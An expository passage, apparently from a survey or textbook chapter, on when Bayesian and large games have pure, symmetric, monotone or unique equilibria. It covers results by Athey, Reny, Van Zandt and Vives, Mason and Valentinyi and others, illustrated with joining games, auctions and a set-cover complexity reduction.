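The coast game still has an asymmetric pure equilibrium, in which one crew always goes east and the other always goes west. Khan, Rath and Sun's *On a private information game without pure strategy equilibria* (1999) gives a game with no pure equilibrium, symmetric or asymmetric. Its two players choose actions in [−1, 1], types are independent and uniform, and payoffs are continuous with private values. He and Sun point out in *On the diffuseness of incomplete information game* (2013) that this example refutes a natural conjecture that results for finite actions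 carry over to general action sets.

Even with two actions, there may be no equilibrium in which every type plays a pure strategy if payoffs depend on who takes each action. *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology*, by Khan, Rath and colleagues, describes a large population in which each player wants to do the opposite of most younger players. Suppose the actions are joining and staying out, and let D(t) be the measure of players younger than t who join minus the measure who stay out. If D became positive at some age, everyone slightly older would stay out, which would bring it back down. It can't become negative either, so it would have to stay at zero. That would require half of each age group to join, but under a pure rule based on age, everyone of the same age takes the same action.

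### Richer types or approximate equilibria

One way to restore symmetric equilibria is to require that the actions can be put in a list. The list may be infinite, as with prices of 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In *Large Distributional Games with Traits*, Khan and colleagues use the marriage lemma to assign types to actions. Each action needs a set of types for which it is a best action, with measure equal to the action's share, and these sets must not overlap. By the lemma, this is possible if, for any finite collection of actions, the types with a best action in the collection have measure at least equal to the actions' combined share.

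This condition always holds in equilibrium because players take only their best actions. In the earlier table, for example, joining is a best action for a measure of 0.6 and staying out for a measure of 0.8, and each needs only 0.5.

If the actions form a continuum, players may need to know more than their own payoffs. *Modeling infinitely many agents* (He, Sun and Sun, 2017) illustrates this with a variant of the earlier example, where player i is indifferent between i and −i instead of between 0 and i. A single player still can't be split between two actions, so no assignment of actions produces the uniform distribution on [−1, 1]. In a second version of the game, every payoff function belongs to two players, so one can choose i and the other −i. The uniform distribution is then an equilibrium outcome in pure strategies, although the distribution of payoff functions is the same in both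 versions.

In the coast game, it would be enough for each boat to be red or blue with equal probability, independently of everything else, because red boats could then go east and blue boats west. But two colours wouldn't help in a game where 30 per cent of each type had to go east. Wei He and colleagues therefore propose a condition called nowhere equivalence, which requires every group of players with positive measure to contain a subgroup that payoff characteristics alone can't pick out. Two colours don't meet this condition, because only payoffs distinguish one red boat's crew from another. Giving each crew an independent, uniformly distributed number does meet it.

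He and Sun (2013) prove in *The Necessity of Nowhere Equivalence* that, for any fixed uncountable compact action set, nowhere equivalence is necessary and sufficient for every large game whose payoffs depend only on the given characteristics to have a pure equilibrium. The earlier proof of necessity used a sequence of games with different action sets, which left open whether the condition was needed for a particular set such as [0, 1].

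*On the diffuseness of incomplete information game* gives a version for finitely many players with independent types and private values. It requires the information a player can act on to be richer, in the same sense, than the information that determines the player's payoffs. This seems realistic, since people usually know many things that don't affect their payoffs.

An older approach makes the space of players or types rich enough to contain the extra information needed for every game. A probability space is countably generated if a countable list of yes-or-no questions identifies its events, apart from events of probability zero. The interval [0, 1] has this property because its events can be identified by asking whether a number exceeds each fraction. A space is saturated if no part of it with positive probability is countably generated. The results of uncountably many independent coin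 tosses form a saturated space.

If payoffs depend on only countably many of these tosses, players can use the others to choose their actions. In 2009 Jerome Keisler and Yeneng Sun proved that, if payoffs may depend on all the information in the space, saturation is necessary and sufficient for every large game with a given uncountable compact action set to have a pure equilibrium.

Saturation makes equilibria pure but not necessarily symmetric in Mas-Colell's sense, since players with the same payoff function may still take different actions. Khan and colleagues show in *Large Distributional Games with Traits* that the interval [0, 1] can reproduce an equilibrium distribution of an atomless game under every assignment of payoff functions to its points if and only if the distribution is symmetric. Reproducing any other distribution in this way requires a saturated space. If a type includes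 everything a player knows, all players do follow the same rule, but that rule may depend on details unrelated to their payoffs.

Saturated spaces also differ from the type spaces in most applications, which are intervals or rectangles. Nowhere equivalence is compatible with both kinds of space. *Regularity properties of distributions of correspondences without countable generation* (2025) extends the theory of large games to payoff characteristics that aren't countably generated.

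The 2021 paper by He and colleagues gives a sufficient condition for pure equilibria in games with finitely many players, general action sets, correlated types and payoffs that depend on other players' types. The condition is also necessary if every game with a given information structure is to have a pure equilibrium. It requires that each payoff, multiplied by the density of the types relative to independent draws, be a sum of finitely many products. In each product, one factor involves actions and only a coarser version of the types, and the other doesn't involve actions. When values are private and types are independent, it is enough that players always know something beyond what affects their own payoffs.

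Under the same condition, players can replace any mixed strategies with pure ones that give the same expected payoffs and action probabilities, even conditional on events defined by the players' types. He and colleagues use this to prove that some games with discontinuous payoffs, including all-pay auctions, have pure equilibria.

Another option is to accept a small error. Carmona (2003), in *Symmetric Approximate Equilibrium Distributions with Finite Support*, calls a distribution an ε-equilibrium if at least a fraction 1 − ε of players choose actions whose payoff is within ε of the best available to them. Carmona proves that a distribution is an equilibrium exactly when it is a limit of symmetric ε-equilibria of games with finitely many types, as ε shrinks to zero.

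The proof first approximates the distribution by one with finitely many types and actions. If players of one type take two different actions, it then gives some of them a slightly different payoff function. For example, in the game with costs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the cost for half the middle group can be raised from 0.5 to 0.501. Those players stay out, and the ones whose cost is still 0.5 join. This resembles Harsanyi's purification but needs only finitely many types.

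In the coast game, suppose there are 100 equally likely types, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, and they alternate between going east and going west. Then |M(t)| never exceeds 0.01, so a crew can gain at most 0.005 by switching sides. The failure of symmetric pure equilibria in the continuous game therefore has little practical importance. Real bids come in whole cents and real positions have limited precision, so an analyst can usually treat the failure as a side effect of modeling both types and actions as continuous.

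### Finding a pure equilibrium with finitely many types

If the game itself has only a few types, the lack of a pure equilibrium is a real feature of the game. Some of these games have a pure equilibrium and others don't, and it can be hard to tell which. With 20 actions and ten types, each player has 20¹⁰ pure strategies, or about ten trillion.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, prove that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard, even for two players in a symmetric game with a uniform prior. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every yes-or-no question whose "yes" answers are easy to check, and no fast method is known for any such problem.

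Their proof starts from set cover, a problem known to be NP-hard. Given a list of items and some sets of these items, the question is whether k of the sets together contain every item. For example, the items might be villages, and each set might be the villages that one radio mast could reach. Conitzer and Sandholm turn any such problem into a game in which each player independently has one of k equally likely types. A player chooses either a mast or a village, and payoffs don't depend on types. The table gives the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

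| | Other chooses mast B | Other chooses village j |
|---|---|---|
| Mast A | 1 | 2 if A reaches j, otherwise 1 |
| Village i | −3k if B reaches i, otherwise 3 | −3k |

Suppose k masts reach every village. Both players can then use the rule that assigns a different one of these masts to each type. A player who chose a village instead would meet a mast that reaches it with probability at least 1/k, so their expected payoff would be at most

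(1/k)(−3k) + ((k − 1)/k)3 = −3/k.

Choosing a mast gives 1, so the rule is a symmetric pure equilibrium. For example, if there are four villages and the masts reach {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, two types can choose the first and last masts. Choosing any village then gives an expected payoff of −1.5.

Conversely, suppose a pure rule is an equilibrium when both players use it. The rule can't assign a village to any type, because that type would meet the same village with probability at least 1/k and again expect at most −3/k. It therefore assigns only masts, and at most k of them. These masts must reach every village, because otherwise a player could choose an unreached village and get 3 instead of 1. A symmetric pure equilibrium thus exists exactly when the answer to the set cover problem is yes.

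Conitzer and Sandholm also rule out asymmetric pure equilibria when no cover exists. If only one player ever chose a village, at least some types of the other player would do best to choose a mast that reached one of the villages the first player chose. But that village would then give the first player a negative expected payoff.

Types in this game serve only to let players spread their choices over at most k masts. If each player also saw an independent random number between 0 and 1, Radner and Rosenthal's theorem would guarantee a pure equilibrium whether or not k masts were enough.

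NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many games have a structure that makes the search much easier. In a joining game with ten possible costs, every pure best response is a cutoff rule, so there are only eleven rules to check instead of 1,024.

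## When do higher types take higher actions?

In the first-price auction, bidders with higher values bid more. In the joining game, everyone with a cost below the cutoff joins. Both equilibrium strategies are monotone, which means that higher types take weakly higher actions. (In the joining game, we count joining as the higher action and a lower cost as a higher type.)

Looking only for monotone equilibria makes the search much easier. Suppose types lie in [0, 1] and there are four actions, 0, 1, 2 and 3. An arbitrary strategy assigns an action to each of infinitely many types, but a monotone strategy can be described by just three cutoffs, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃. Types below x₁ take action 0, types between x₁ and x₂ take action 1, and so on. If types are atomless, the actions of types exactly at a cutoff don't matter. This approach works only if a player whose rivals use monotone strategies has a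 monotone best response.

### Single crossing

The usual condition for this is single crossing. Suppose the other players use the strategy s, and take any two actions a < a′ and any two types t < t′. Single crossing requires that

if U(a′, t; s) ≥ U(a, t; s), then U(a′, t′; s) ≥ U(a, t′; s),

and that the same is true with > in both places. As the type rises, the gain from the higher action can change from negative to positive but not back again. Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, requires this only when the other players use monotone strategies.

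The joining game satisfies single crossing when costs are independent. The expected value of v(x) is then the same for every type, so the gain from joining rises as c falls, whatever the others do and whether v is increasing or decreasing.

In the first-price auction, let H(b) be the probability that a bid of b wins. Raising the bid from b to b′ changes the payoff of a bidder with value v by

v(H(b′) − H(b)) − (b′H(b′) − bH(b)).

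A higher bid is at least as likely to win, so this expression never falls as v rises.

Correlated types can break single crossing. Take the two firms that buy the same fuel, but let their costs vary continuously. Each firm's cost is equally likely to be low (uniform on [0, 1/2]) or high (uniform on [1/2, 1]), and with probability 0.8 both costs are low or both are high. The firms play the joining game with v(x) = 1 − x. The following rule is a symmetric equilibrium:

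- With a low cost, join if it is at most 4/11.
- With a high cost, join if it is at most 7/11.

Under this rule, a firm joins with probability 8/11 if its cost is low and 3/11 if it is high. A low-cost firm expects its rival to join with probability 0.8 × 8/11 + 0.2 × 3/11 = 7/11, so joining is worth 4/11 to it. By the same calculation, joining is worth 7/11 to a high-cost firm. Firms with costs between 4/11 and 1/2 stay out because their rival is likely to join, while firms with costs between 1/2 and 7/11 join.

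No single cutoff gives a symmetric equilibrium here. If the cutoff were below 1/2, a firm with a cost just above 1/2 would expect its rival to join with probability at most 0.2, so it would want to join. If the cutoff were 1/2 or more, a firm with a cost just below 1/2 would expect its rival to join with probability at least 0.8, so it would want to stay out.

Athey gives conditions on payoffs and types that rule out such cases. Single crossing holds if types are affiliated (a strong form of positive correlation) and if a higher action becomes more attractive when the other players take higher actions or when anyone's type is higher. The two firms' costs are affiliated, but joining becomes less attractive when the rival joins. If v increased with x, the game would meet Athey's conditions.

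A second set of conditions covers many pricing games, where a firm's type is its cost. Payoffs must be nonnegative, and the percentage gain from a higher price, rather than the absolute gain, must rise with the other firms' prices and with costs. A firm's margin meets this condition, since a price rise from 10 to 11 increases the margin by 20 per cent if the cost is 5, but by 50 per cent if it is 8. Demand also meets it if customers become less sensitive to a firm's price when its rivals charge more.

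*Correlation of Types in Bayesian Games* (de Castro, 2012) uses a different condition on correlation, called richness. It requires every set of types with positive probability to contain two types, one higher than the other, that have the same beliefs about the other players. The two firms satisfy it because all low-cost firms have the same beliefs, and so do all high-cost firms. If higher types gain strictly more from higher actions when beliefs are the same, two such types can't both be indifferent between a higher and a lower action. Almost no type is then indifferent, so every equilibrium is pure, though it may not be monotone.

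In the two firms' example, the density of costs is constant on each square of a two-by-two grid. For first-price auctions with such a density, De Castro gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a symmetric monotone equilibrium. With two bidders and a k-by-k grid, the number of steps to check these conditions grows only in proportion to k².

### From cutoffs to an equilibrium

Athey proves that a monotone pure equilibrium exists if there are finitely many actions, types have a bounded joint density, and single crossing holds. Types may be correlated and may directly affect other players' payoffs, neither of which the splitting argument for independent private values allowed.

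The proof applies Kakutani's theorem to lists of cutoffs. These lists form a compact convex set, and interim payoffs vary continuously with the cutoffs because moving a cutoff slightly changes the behaviour of only a few types. The hard part is showing that the best responses to a given list form a convex set. For this, Athey averages the cutoffs of two strategies rather than their actions, since there may be no action halfway between 0 and 1.

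For example, suppose the actions are 0, 1 and 2, and the lists (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) are both best responses. Their average is (0.4, 0.6), which assigns action 1 to type 0.5 although neither original list does. Action 1 is still optimal for this type. The first list assigns action 1 to type 0.3, so type 0.3 likes it at least as much as action 0. By single crossing, type 0.5 does too. The second list assigns action 0 to type 0.5, so action 0 is optimal for that type, and action 1 must be too.

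In a symmetric game, one can apply the argument to a single list of cutoffs that all the other players use. The fixed point is then a symmetric monotone equilibrium.

If actions form an interval, Athey solves the game on finer and finer grids of actions and takes a limit. This works because, by Helly's theorem, any bounded sequence of monotone functions has a subsequence that converges to a monotone function. The earlier rules had no convergent subsequence because they switched between joining and staying out on ever smaller intervals, which monotone rules can't do. If payoffs are continuous in actions, the limit is an equilibrium.

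The coast game has continuous payoffs but no symmetric pure equilibrium, so single crossing must fail there. Suppose one crew always goes east, to position t. This strategy is monotone, but the other crew's best response is to go west, to position −t, which falls as t rises.

Auctions need an extra step because payoffs jump at ties. Athey shows that, under further conditions, two bidders can't both make the same bid with positive probability in the limit. If they did, one of them would gain by bidding slightly more when bids are restricted to a fine grid. Without such ties, payoffs are continuous at the limit, so the rest of the argument applies.

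Actions can also have several dimensions. A firm may choose both a price and an advertising budget, and the action (1, 0) is neither higher nor lower than (0, 1). McAdams (2003), in *Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information*, extends Athey's theorem to such actions and to types with several dimensions. If two actions are available, their component-by-component maximum and minimum must be available as well. Besides single crossing, McAdams assumes that a player's payoff is quasi-supermodular in their own action. For any actions a and a′, with minimum a ∧ a′ and maximum a ∨ a′,

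if U(a) ≥ U(a ∧ a′), then U(a ∨ a′) ≥ U(a′),

and the same must be true with > in both places. In the example, this means that if advertising is worthwhile at a low price, it is also worthwhile at a high one.

### Moving from one best response to another

Athey and McAdams put most of their effort into proving that sets of best responses are convex. In 2011, Reny showed that the sets only need to be contractible, which means that one can shrink each set continuously to a point without leaving it. A plus sign is contractible, since every point can slide along its arm to the centre, but it is not convex. A 1946 theorem by Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery guarantees a fixed point for maps whose values are contractible sets.

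Sometimes the set of monotone strategies can't be represented as a convex set. Suppose the available actions are (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1) and (1, 1). No two of the first three are ordered, so a monotone strategy can use at most one of them, below some cutoff type, and must use (1, 1) above it. The set of monotone strategies is therefore like three line segments that meet at the strategy "always choose (1, 1)". It is contractible, since lowering its cutoff moves any strategy continuously to the meeting point.

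The same idea works for sets of best responses because optimality holds type by type. If two strategies are both best responses, then so is any strategy that follows one of them for some types and the other for the rest. Suppose types are uniform on [0, 1], let s be any monotone best response, and let s̄ be the largest one. For each τ between 0 and 1, define a new strategy by

h(τ, s)(t) = s(t) if t ≤ 1 − τ, and s̄(t) if t > 1 − τ.

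At τ = 0, everyone follows s. As τ rises, the highest types switch to s̄ first, followed by lower and lower types, until everyone has switched.

For example, suppose the actions are 0, 1 and 2. Types below 0.2 have 0 as their only best action, types between 0.2 and 0.6 are indifferent between 0 and 1, and types above 0.6 are indifferent between 1 and 2. Let s be the smallest best response, which assigns 0 to types below 0.6 and 1 to the rest. The switch proceeds as follows:

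| τ | Types taking 0 | Types taking 1 | Types taking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 | None |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 |

The strategy in the last row is s̄, so nothing changes after τ = 0.8. To prove that this procedure contracts the set of monotone best responses to s̄, Reny needs three facts:

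1. Every strategy along the way is a best response, because each type follows either s or s̄.
2. Every strategy along the way is monotone, because the types that have switched are the highest ones and s̄ is never below s. Switching the lowest types first could violate this. If only the types below 0.3 had switched in the example, types between 0.2 and 0.3 would take action 1 while those between 0.3 and 0.6 took action 0.
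3. The strategy changes continuously, because a small increase in τ affects only a few types. An atom would break this, since a whole block of players would switch at once.

Reny uses single crossing only to ensure that a monotone best response exists, and the half of the condition with ≥ is enough for that. Even this weaker condition can fail in first-price auctions where bidders differ and must choose from separate finite sets of bids. But Reny and Zamir (2004) showed that monotone best responses still exist in these auctions, so Reny's theorem applies.

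The theorem assumes that types are atomless, the action set is compact, and payoffs are continuous in actions, along with some technical conditions on the orderings. It also requires each player to have a monotone best response whenever the others use monotone strategies. Finally, taking the higher of two such responses, type by type, must give another best response. This last condition always holds when any two actions are ordered.

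Reny's theorem allows types to be perfectly correlated. Unlike Milgrom and Weber's theorem, it covers the earlier game in which two players have the same cost and want to match actions, because the best response to a monotone strategy is to copy it.

Reny's Theorem 4.5 guarantees a symmetric monotone equilibrium in symmetric games, and its conditions on best responses need to hold only when all the other players use the same strategy. The proof uses one map for all players, as for finite games, but this map takes each monotone strategy to the set of monotone best responses to it. The map has a fixed point by the argument above.

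The printed theorem misstates a condition. It requires each player's set of "monotone pure strategies" to be nonempty and to contain the higher of any two of its members, but the proof uses the set of monotone best responses. The printed condition always holds, because constant strategies are monotone and so is the higher of two monotone strategies. The theorem as printed would therefore imply that the coast game has a symmetric pure equilibrium, but it has none.

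### When a higher value leads to a lower bid

In some games, the obvious ordering of types is wrong. One example is a uniform-price auction for two identical units, where each bidder submits two bids. The two highest bids win, and the winners pay the third-highest bid for each unit. A bidder's type consists of the value of a first unit and the additional value of a second.

McAdams (2007), in *On the failure of monotonicity in uniform-price auctions*, shows that risk-averse bidders may bid strictly less for some units when they value every unit strictly more, even when their values are independent and private. In one example, the only monotone equilibria are trivial ones, in which one bidder bids very high on every unit and everyone else bids zero.

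This example shows how risk aversion can have this effect. Suppose a single rival's higher bid is always 4 and lower bid is 4 or 2 with equal probability. A bidder values a first unit at 5 and a second at 4.9, and gets utility √w from a gain of w. Bidding above 4 for both units wins both at a price of 4 each, for a gain of 1.9. If the bidder cuts the second bid to 1, they win only one unit, at a price of 4 or 2, and gain 1 or 3. The certain gain has utility √1.9 ≈ 1.378, while the risky one has expected utility (√1 + √3)/2 ≈ 1.366. The bidder therefore prefers to bid high for both units.

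Now suppose the values rise to 9 and 4.95. Bidding high for both units gives a gain of 5.95, with utility 2.439. Cutting the second bid gives a gain of 5 or 7, with expected utility 2.441, so the bidder now prefers the lower second bid. The high value of the first unit makes the bidder richer and more willing to take a risk for a lower price. With risk-neutral bidders, the first value would cancel out of this comparison.

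Reny restores single crossing by changing the order of types. Let α be the ratio of marginal utility at the worst possible outcome to marginal utility at the best, minus 1. For two units, a type (t₁′, t₂′) counts as higher than (t₁, t₂) only if

t₁′ ≥ t₁ and t₂′ − t₂ ≥ α(t₁′ − t₁).

The second value has to rise enough to outweigh the effect of being richer. In the calculation above, gains range from 1 to 7, so α is at least √7 − 1 ≈ 1.65. The first value rises by 4, so the second would have to rise by at least 6.6, but it rises by only 0.05. Reny's order therefore doesn't rank the two types, and the lower second bid doesn't violate monotonicity.

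Reny uses this order to prove that a nontrivial monotone pure equilibrium exists when types are independent across bidders. For risk-neutral bidders, α is zero and the order is the usual one. The more risk-averse bidders are, the fewer pairs of types it ranks, and the less we can infer from a monotone equilibrium about how bids depend on values. The order can't be arbitrarily sparse, because if no two types were ranked, every strategy would count as monotone, and the limits that the proof relies on might not exist. One of Reny's technical conditions therefore requires every set of types with positive probability to contain two ranked types, with a type from a fixed countable list between them.

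### Starting from the highest and lowest strategies

Stronger results are available for games with strategic complements, in which each player wants to take a higher action when the others do. The joining game is of this kind if v increases with x. Van Zandt and Vives (2007), in *Monotone equilibria in Bayesian games of strategic complementarities*, prove that some of these games have a greatest and a least equilibrium, both monotone. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, gives three conditions:

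1. Raising one component of a player's action makes it more attractive to raise the others, and so does a rise in the other players' actions.
2. Higher actions become more attractive as any player's type rises.
3. Players with higher types believe that the others are likely to have higher types as well, or at least no less likely.

Affiliated types satisfy the third condition. Unlike Athey's and Reny's theorems, this one also allows types with positive probability.

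The proof constructs the greatest equilibrium by repeated best response. It starts from the strategy s⁰, under which every type takes the highest action. Let s¹ be the largest best response to s⁰, s² the largest best response to s¹, and so on. No strategy is higher than s⁰, so s¹ ≤ s⁰. The largest best response rises and falls with the others' strategies, so s² ≤ s¹, and likewise each later strategy is no higher than the one before. Each type's actions therefore fall towards a limit, and because payoffs are continuous, the limiting strategy is an equilibrium. It is monotone because s⁰ is monotone and, by the second and third conditions, the largest best response to a monotone strategy is also monotone.

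No other equilibrium is higher. Any equilibrium e is below s⁰, and taking largest best responses preserves the order, so e is also below s¹, s² and the limit. Starting from the lowest action gives the least equilibrium in the same way. The game may have other equilibria that aren't monotone, but they all lie between these two.

In a symmetric game, the greatest and least equilibria are symmetric. All players start from the same strategy and have the same best responses, so their strategies are identical in every round of best responses. The result can also be proved without using rounds. If (r, s) is the greatest equilibrium of a two-player game, then (s, r) is also an equilibrium by symmetry. The greatest equilibrium is at least as high as any other for both players, so r ≥ s and s ≥ r, which means r = s. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, state this result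 for symmetric games in general and note that if players benefit when others take higher actions, the greatest equilibrium is the best one for everybody.

Vives applies the theorem to a joining game with normally distributed costs. Suppose costs are independent with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/4, and v(x) = x. If everyone joins, joining is worth 1, so the best response is to join if one's cost is at most 1, as it is for 97.7 per cent of players. Joining is then worth 0.977, and the share who join falls to 97.2 per cent and eventually to 97.0 per cent. Starting from nobody joining, the share rises to 2.3 per cent, then 2.8 per cent and eventually 3.0 per cent. Both limits are equilibria, as is a cutoff of 1/2, between them. By contrast, when v(x) = 1 − x and costs are uniform, repeated best response can alternate forever between two rules.

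The theorem doesn't cover most auctions, because bids are not strategic complements. Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction values the object at 1, and the rival bids 0.2 or some higher amount h with equal probability. If h is 0.5, the best bid is just over 0.5, and if h rises to 0.55, the best bid rises to just over 0.55. But if h rises to 0.7, the best bid falls to just over 0.2, which gives an expected payoff of about 0.4, while outbidding h would give only 0.3.

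### Equilibria without jumps

A monotone strategy can jump, as the cutoff rule in the joining game does. Su and Xu (2026), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, give conditions under which the greatest and least equilibria are continuous as well as monotone. Their theorem assumes that:

- The sets of types and actions are compact and convex, and the component-by-component maximum and minimum of any two actions are also available.
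- A player's marginal payoff from their own action falls at a rate of at least σ > 0 as that action rises, a property called strong concavity.
- Marginal payoffs are bounded and change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the others' actions or in the player's own type.
- A player's beliefs about the others also change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the player's type.
- Interim payoffs satisfy the weak forms of quasi-supermodularity and single crossing, with single crossing applying both to the player's own type and to the others' strategies.

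Strong concavity gives each type a single best action, and the bounds limit how fast that action changes with type. The limit is κ/σ, where κ is the greatest rate at which a player's expected marginal payoff changes with their own type. Su and Xu follow Van Zandt and Vives in starting from the highest and lowest strategies and repeatedly taking best responses. The limit holds in every round, so it also holds for the equilibria that the process reaches.

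For example, suppose the members of a team have independent costs c, uniform on [0, 1], and each chooses an effort a between 0 and 2. Their payoff is

a(1 + m/2 − c) − a²/2,

where m is the average effort of the others. If a member expects m to average M, their best effort is 1 + M/2 − c. Starting from the highest effort, M = 2, the best response is 2 − c, which averages 1.5. The next is 1.75 − c, then 1.625 − c, and the limit is 1.5 − c. Starting from zero effort leads to the same limit. Here σ and κ are both 1, so two members' efforts can differ by no more than their costs do, and in equilibrium they differ by exactly that amount.

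The theorem doesn't cover the joining game, because its two actions don't form a convex set. It also doesn't cover the first-price auction, because a slightly higher bid can turn a loss into a win. The auction's equilibrium bids are still continuous in value, but we proved that by solving the differential equation.

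## When is there only one symmetric equilibrium, and are there asymmetric ones?

The joining game has just one symmetric equilibrium if joining becomes less attractive as more people join. If it instead becomes more attractive, there can be several, as in the earlier example with normally distributed costs. People may then join or stay out because they expect others to do the same.

### A joining game with three equilibria

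Suppose a large population has costs spread evenly over [0, 1], and v(x) = 3x² − 2x³. This function is S-shaped, as it might be for a messaging service that is nearly useless with few users and gains value fastest when half the population has signed up. The equilibrium condition x = F(v(x)) becomes x = 3x² − 2x³, or

x(2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0.

The game therefore has three equilibria:

| Share who join | Value of joining | Average payoff | Slope of v |
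|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Almost everyone would be better off if all joined, but no one can bring this about alone. When nobody else joins, a player with cost 0.1 loses 0.1 by joining. (The middle equilibrium is also unstable, in the sense that players who keep adjusting tend to move away from it.)

Let T(x) = F(v(x)), so that an equilibrium is a point where T(x) = x. Between two such points, T rises by as much as x does, so its average slope is 1. If the slope of T is always below 1, there is at most one equilibrium.

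A steep stretch makes several equilibria possible but doesn't guarantee them. If the government pays each joiner a subsidy of 0.1, "everyone joins" is the only remaining equilibrium, because the gap between x and v(x) is never more than 0.096 and the subsidy always exceeds it. The subsidy can therefore take the population from nobody joining to everybody joining, whereas in the earlier congested game crowding cancelled half the effect of a subsidy.

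If the effect of numbers is reversed, so that v(x) = 1 − 3x² + 2x³, then T falls as x rises. It can therefore equal x only once, at x = 1/2, where its slope is −1.5. However steeply T falls, there can't be a second symmetric equilibrium.

### Spreading out the types

Mason and Valentinyi (2007), in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, give a condition that rules out any second equilibrium, symmetric or not. With two actions, it concerns the gain from taking the higher action instead of the lower one, and it uses two constants:

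- Whatever the others do, a rise in a player's type raises the gain by at least φ₁ times that rise.
- If the others' cutoffs move by at most d, the gain changes by at most φ₂d.

If φ₂ < φ₁, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it is pure and monotone.

The first property ensures that every best response is a cutoff rule. If the others' cutoffs move by d, a player's own cutoff has to move by at most (φ₂/φ₁)d, which is less than d, to restore indifference. Suppose two equilibria had cutoffs that differed by at most D. Each equilibrium is the best response to itself, so their cutoffs could differ by at most (φ₂/φ₁)D. Repeating the argument shrinks this bound to zero, so the two equilibria are the same. A map that brings points closer together in this way is called a contraction.

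In the joining game with independent costs, φ₁ = 1, because a cost that is lower by some amount raises the gain from joining by the same amount. If the others' cutoffs move by d, each player's probability of joining changes by at most d times the highest density of costs. The expected value of v(x) then changes by at most that amount times the steepest slope of v. The condition is therefore

(highest density of costs) × (steepest slope of v) < 1,

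where the slope counts as positive whether v rises or falls. For v(x) = 3x² − 2x³, the steepest slope is 1.5, and different ranges of uniform costs give these results in a large population:

| Costs uniform on | Density × slope | Equilibrium shares |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| [0, 1.1] | 1.36 | 0, 0.64, 0.86 |
| [0, 1.2] | 1.25 | 0 |
| [−0.5, 1.5] | 0.75 | 0.5 |

In the last row, a quarter of the population would join even if no one else did, and another quarter never joins. That is enough people choosing independently of the others that the extreme outcomes are no longer equilibria. The third row fails the condition but still has a unique equilibrium, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

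If types are correlated, a player's type also affects what they expect the others to do. Mason and Valentinyi's condition for this case is

δ > ιω + νκ.

Here δ is the minimum rate at which the gain rises with a player's own type, and ω is the largest possible size of the gain. The constant ι measures how fast beliefs about the others change with type, ν is the highest density that any belief assigns to another player's type, and κ is the most the others' actions can change the gain. Types must therefore be spread out (low ν), and similar types must have similar beliefs (low ι). The two firms that buy the same fuel violate the second requirement if their costs vary continuously, because beliefs jump at a cost of 1/2. As we saw, that game has no symmetric equilibrium with a single cutoff.

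The term νκ is too small when a player has several opponents, because it leaves out the greater chance that at least one of them changes action. For example, with v(x) = 3x² − 2x³ and independent costs on [0, 1.1], the condition holds, since δ = 1, ι = 0 and νκ = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. But with 101 players the game has three symmetric equilibria, in which each player joins with probability 0, 0.65 or 0.85. The condition based on the slope of v does not have this problem.

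Uniqueness can also arise when types are almost identical. In the global games that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, players observe slightly noisy signals of a common state. Suppose each cost in the joining game is a common component plus a tiny independent error, and the common component can range from well below 0 to well above 1. A player at the cutoff has little idea whether their own error is high or low, so they consider every share of players with lower costs about equally likely. The average of 3x² − 2x³ over [0, 1] is 1/2, so the cutoff must be close to 1/2. Mason and Valentinyi point out that this argument requires strategic complements and some types with a dominant action, while theirs requires neither.

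When actions are continuous, strongly concave payoffs can replace the spread of types. Su and Xu compare σ, the minimum rate at which a player's marginal payoff falls as their own action rises, with τ, the maximum rate at which it changes with any one other player's action. In a symmetric game with n players, their condition for a unique equilibrium becomes

(n − 1)τ/σ < 1.

Each round of best responses then multiplies any difference between two strategies by at most this ratio. In the earlier team example, the ratio is 1/2, so the distance to the equilibrium halved in every round.

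Su and Xu apply the condition to three firms that choose how much to produce. The price falls by β for each unit produced, and a firm with type θ has cost θa + γa²/2 for output a. A rival's extra unit lowers a firm's marginal payoff by β, and the firm's own extra unit lowers it by 2β + γ. The ratio of the two rivals' combined effect to the firm's own is 2β/(2β + γ), which is below 1 whenever γ is positive. With four firms the ratio would be 3β/(2β + γ), so the condition would hold only if γ > β. The theorem allows types to be correlated in any way, but again it doesn't cover the joining game.

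### When players have similar information

If a game has several symmetric equilibria, correlation between types affects how far apart they can be. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information in Games*, study pure symmetric equilibria of games with two actions and finitely many types. They call information more similar if players of each type consider any given opponent more likely to share their type and no more likely to have any particular other type, while the overall distribution of each player's type stays the same.

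In private-value games where the gain from joining rises linearly with the number of others who join, making information more similar never lowers the largest share of players who join in any symmetric equilibrium, and never raises the smallest share. Conversely, any change in information that has either of these effects in every such game must make information more similar.

For example, let v(x) = x, and suppose each of two firms is equally likely to have low or high costs. Their costs are independent under the first prior and match with probability 0.8 under the second.

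| Low cost | High cost | Share who join, independent costs | Share who join, similar costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 or 1/2 |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1/2 or 1 |

In the first row, high-cost firms never join. If low-cost firms join, they expect it to be worth 0.5 under the first prior, which is less than their cost, but 0.8 under the second. In the second row, low-cost firms always join. Under the first prior, a high-cost firm therefore expects joining to be worth at least 0.5, so it joins too. Under the second prior, it may expect only 0.2 and stay out.

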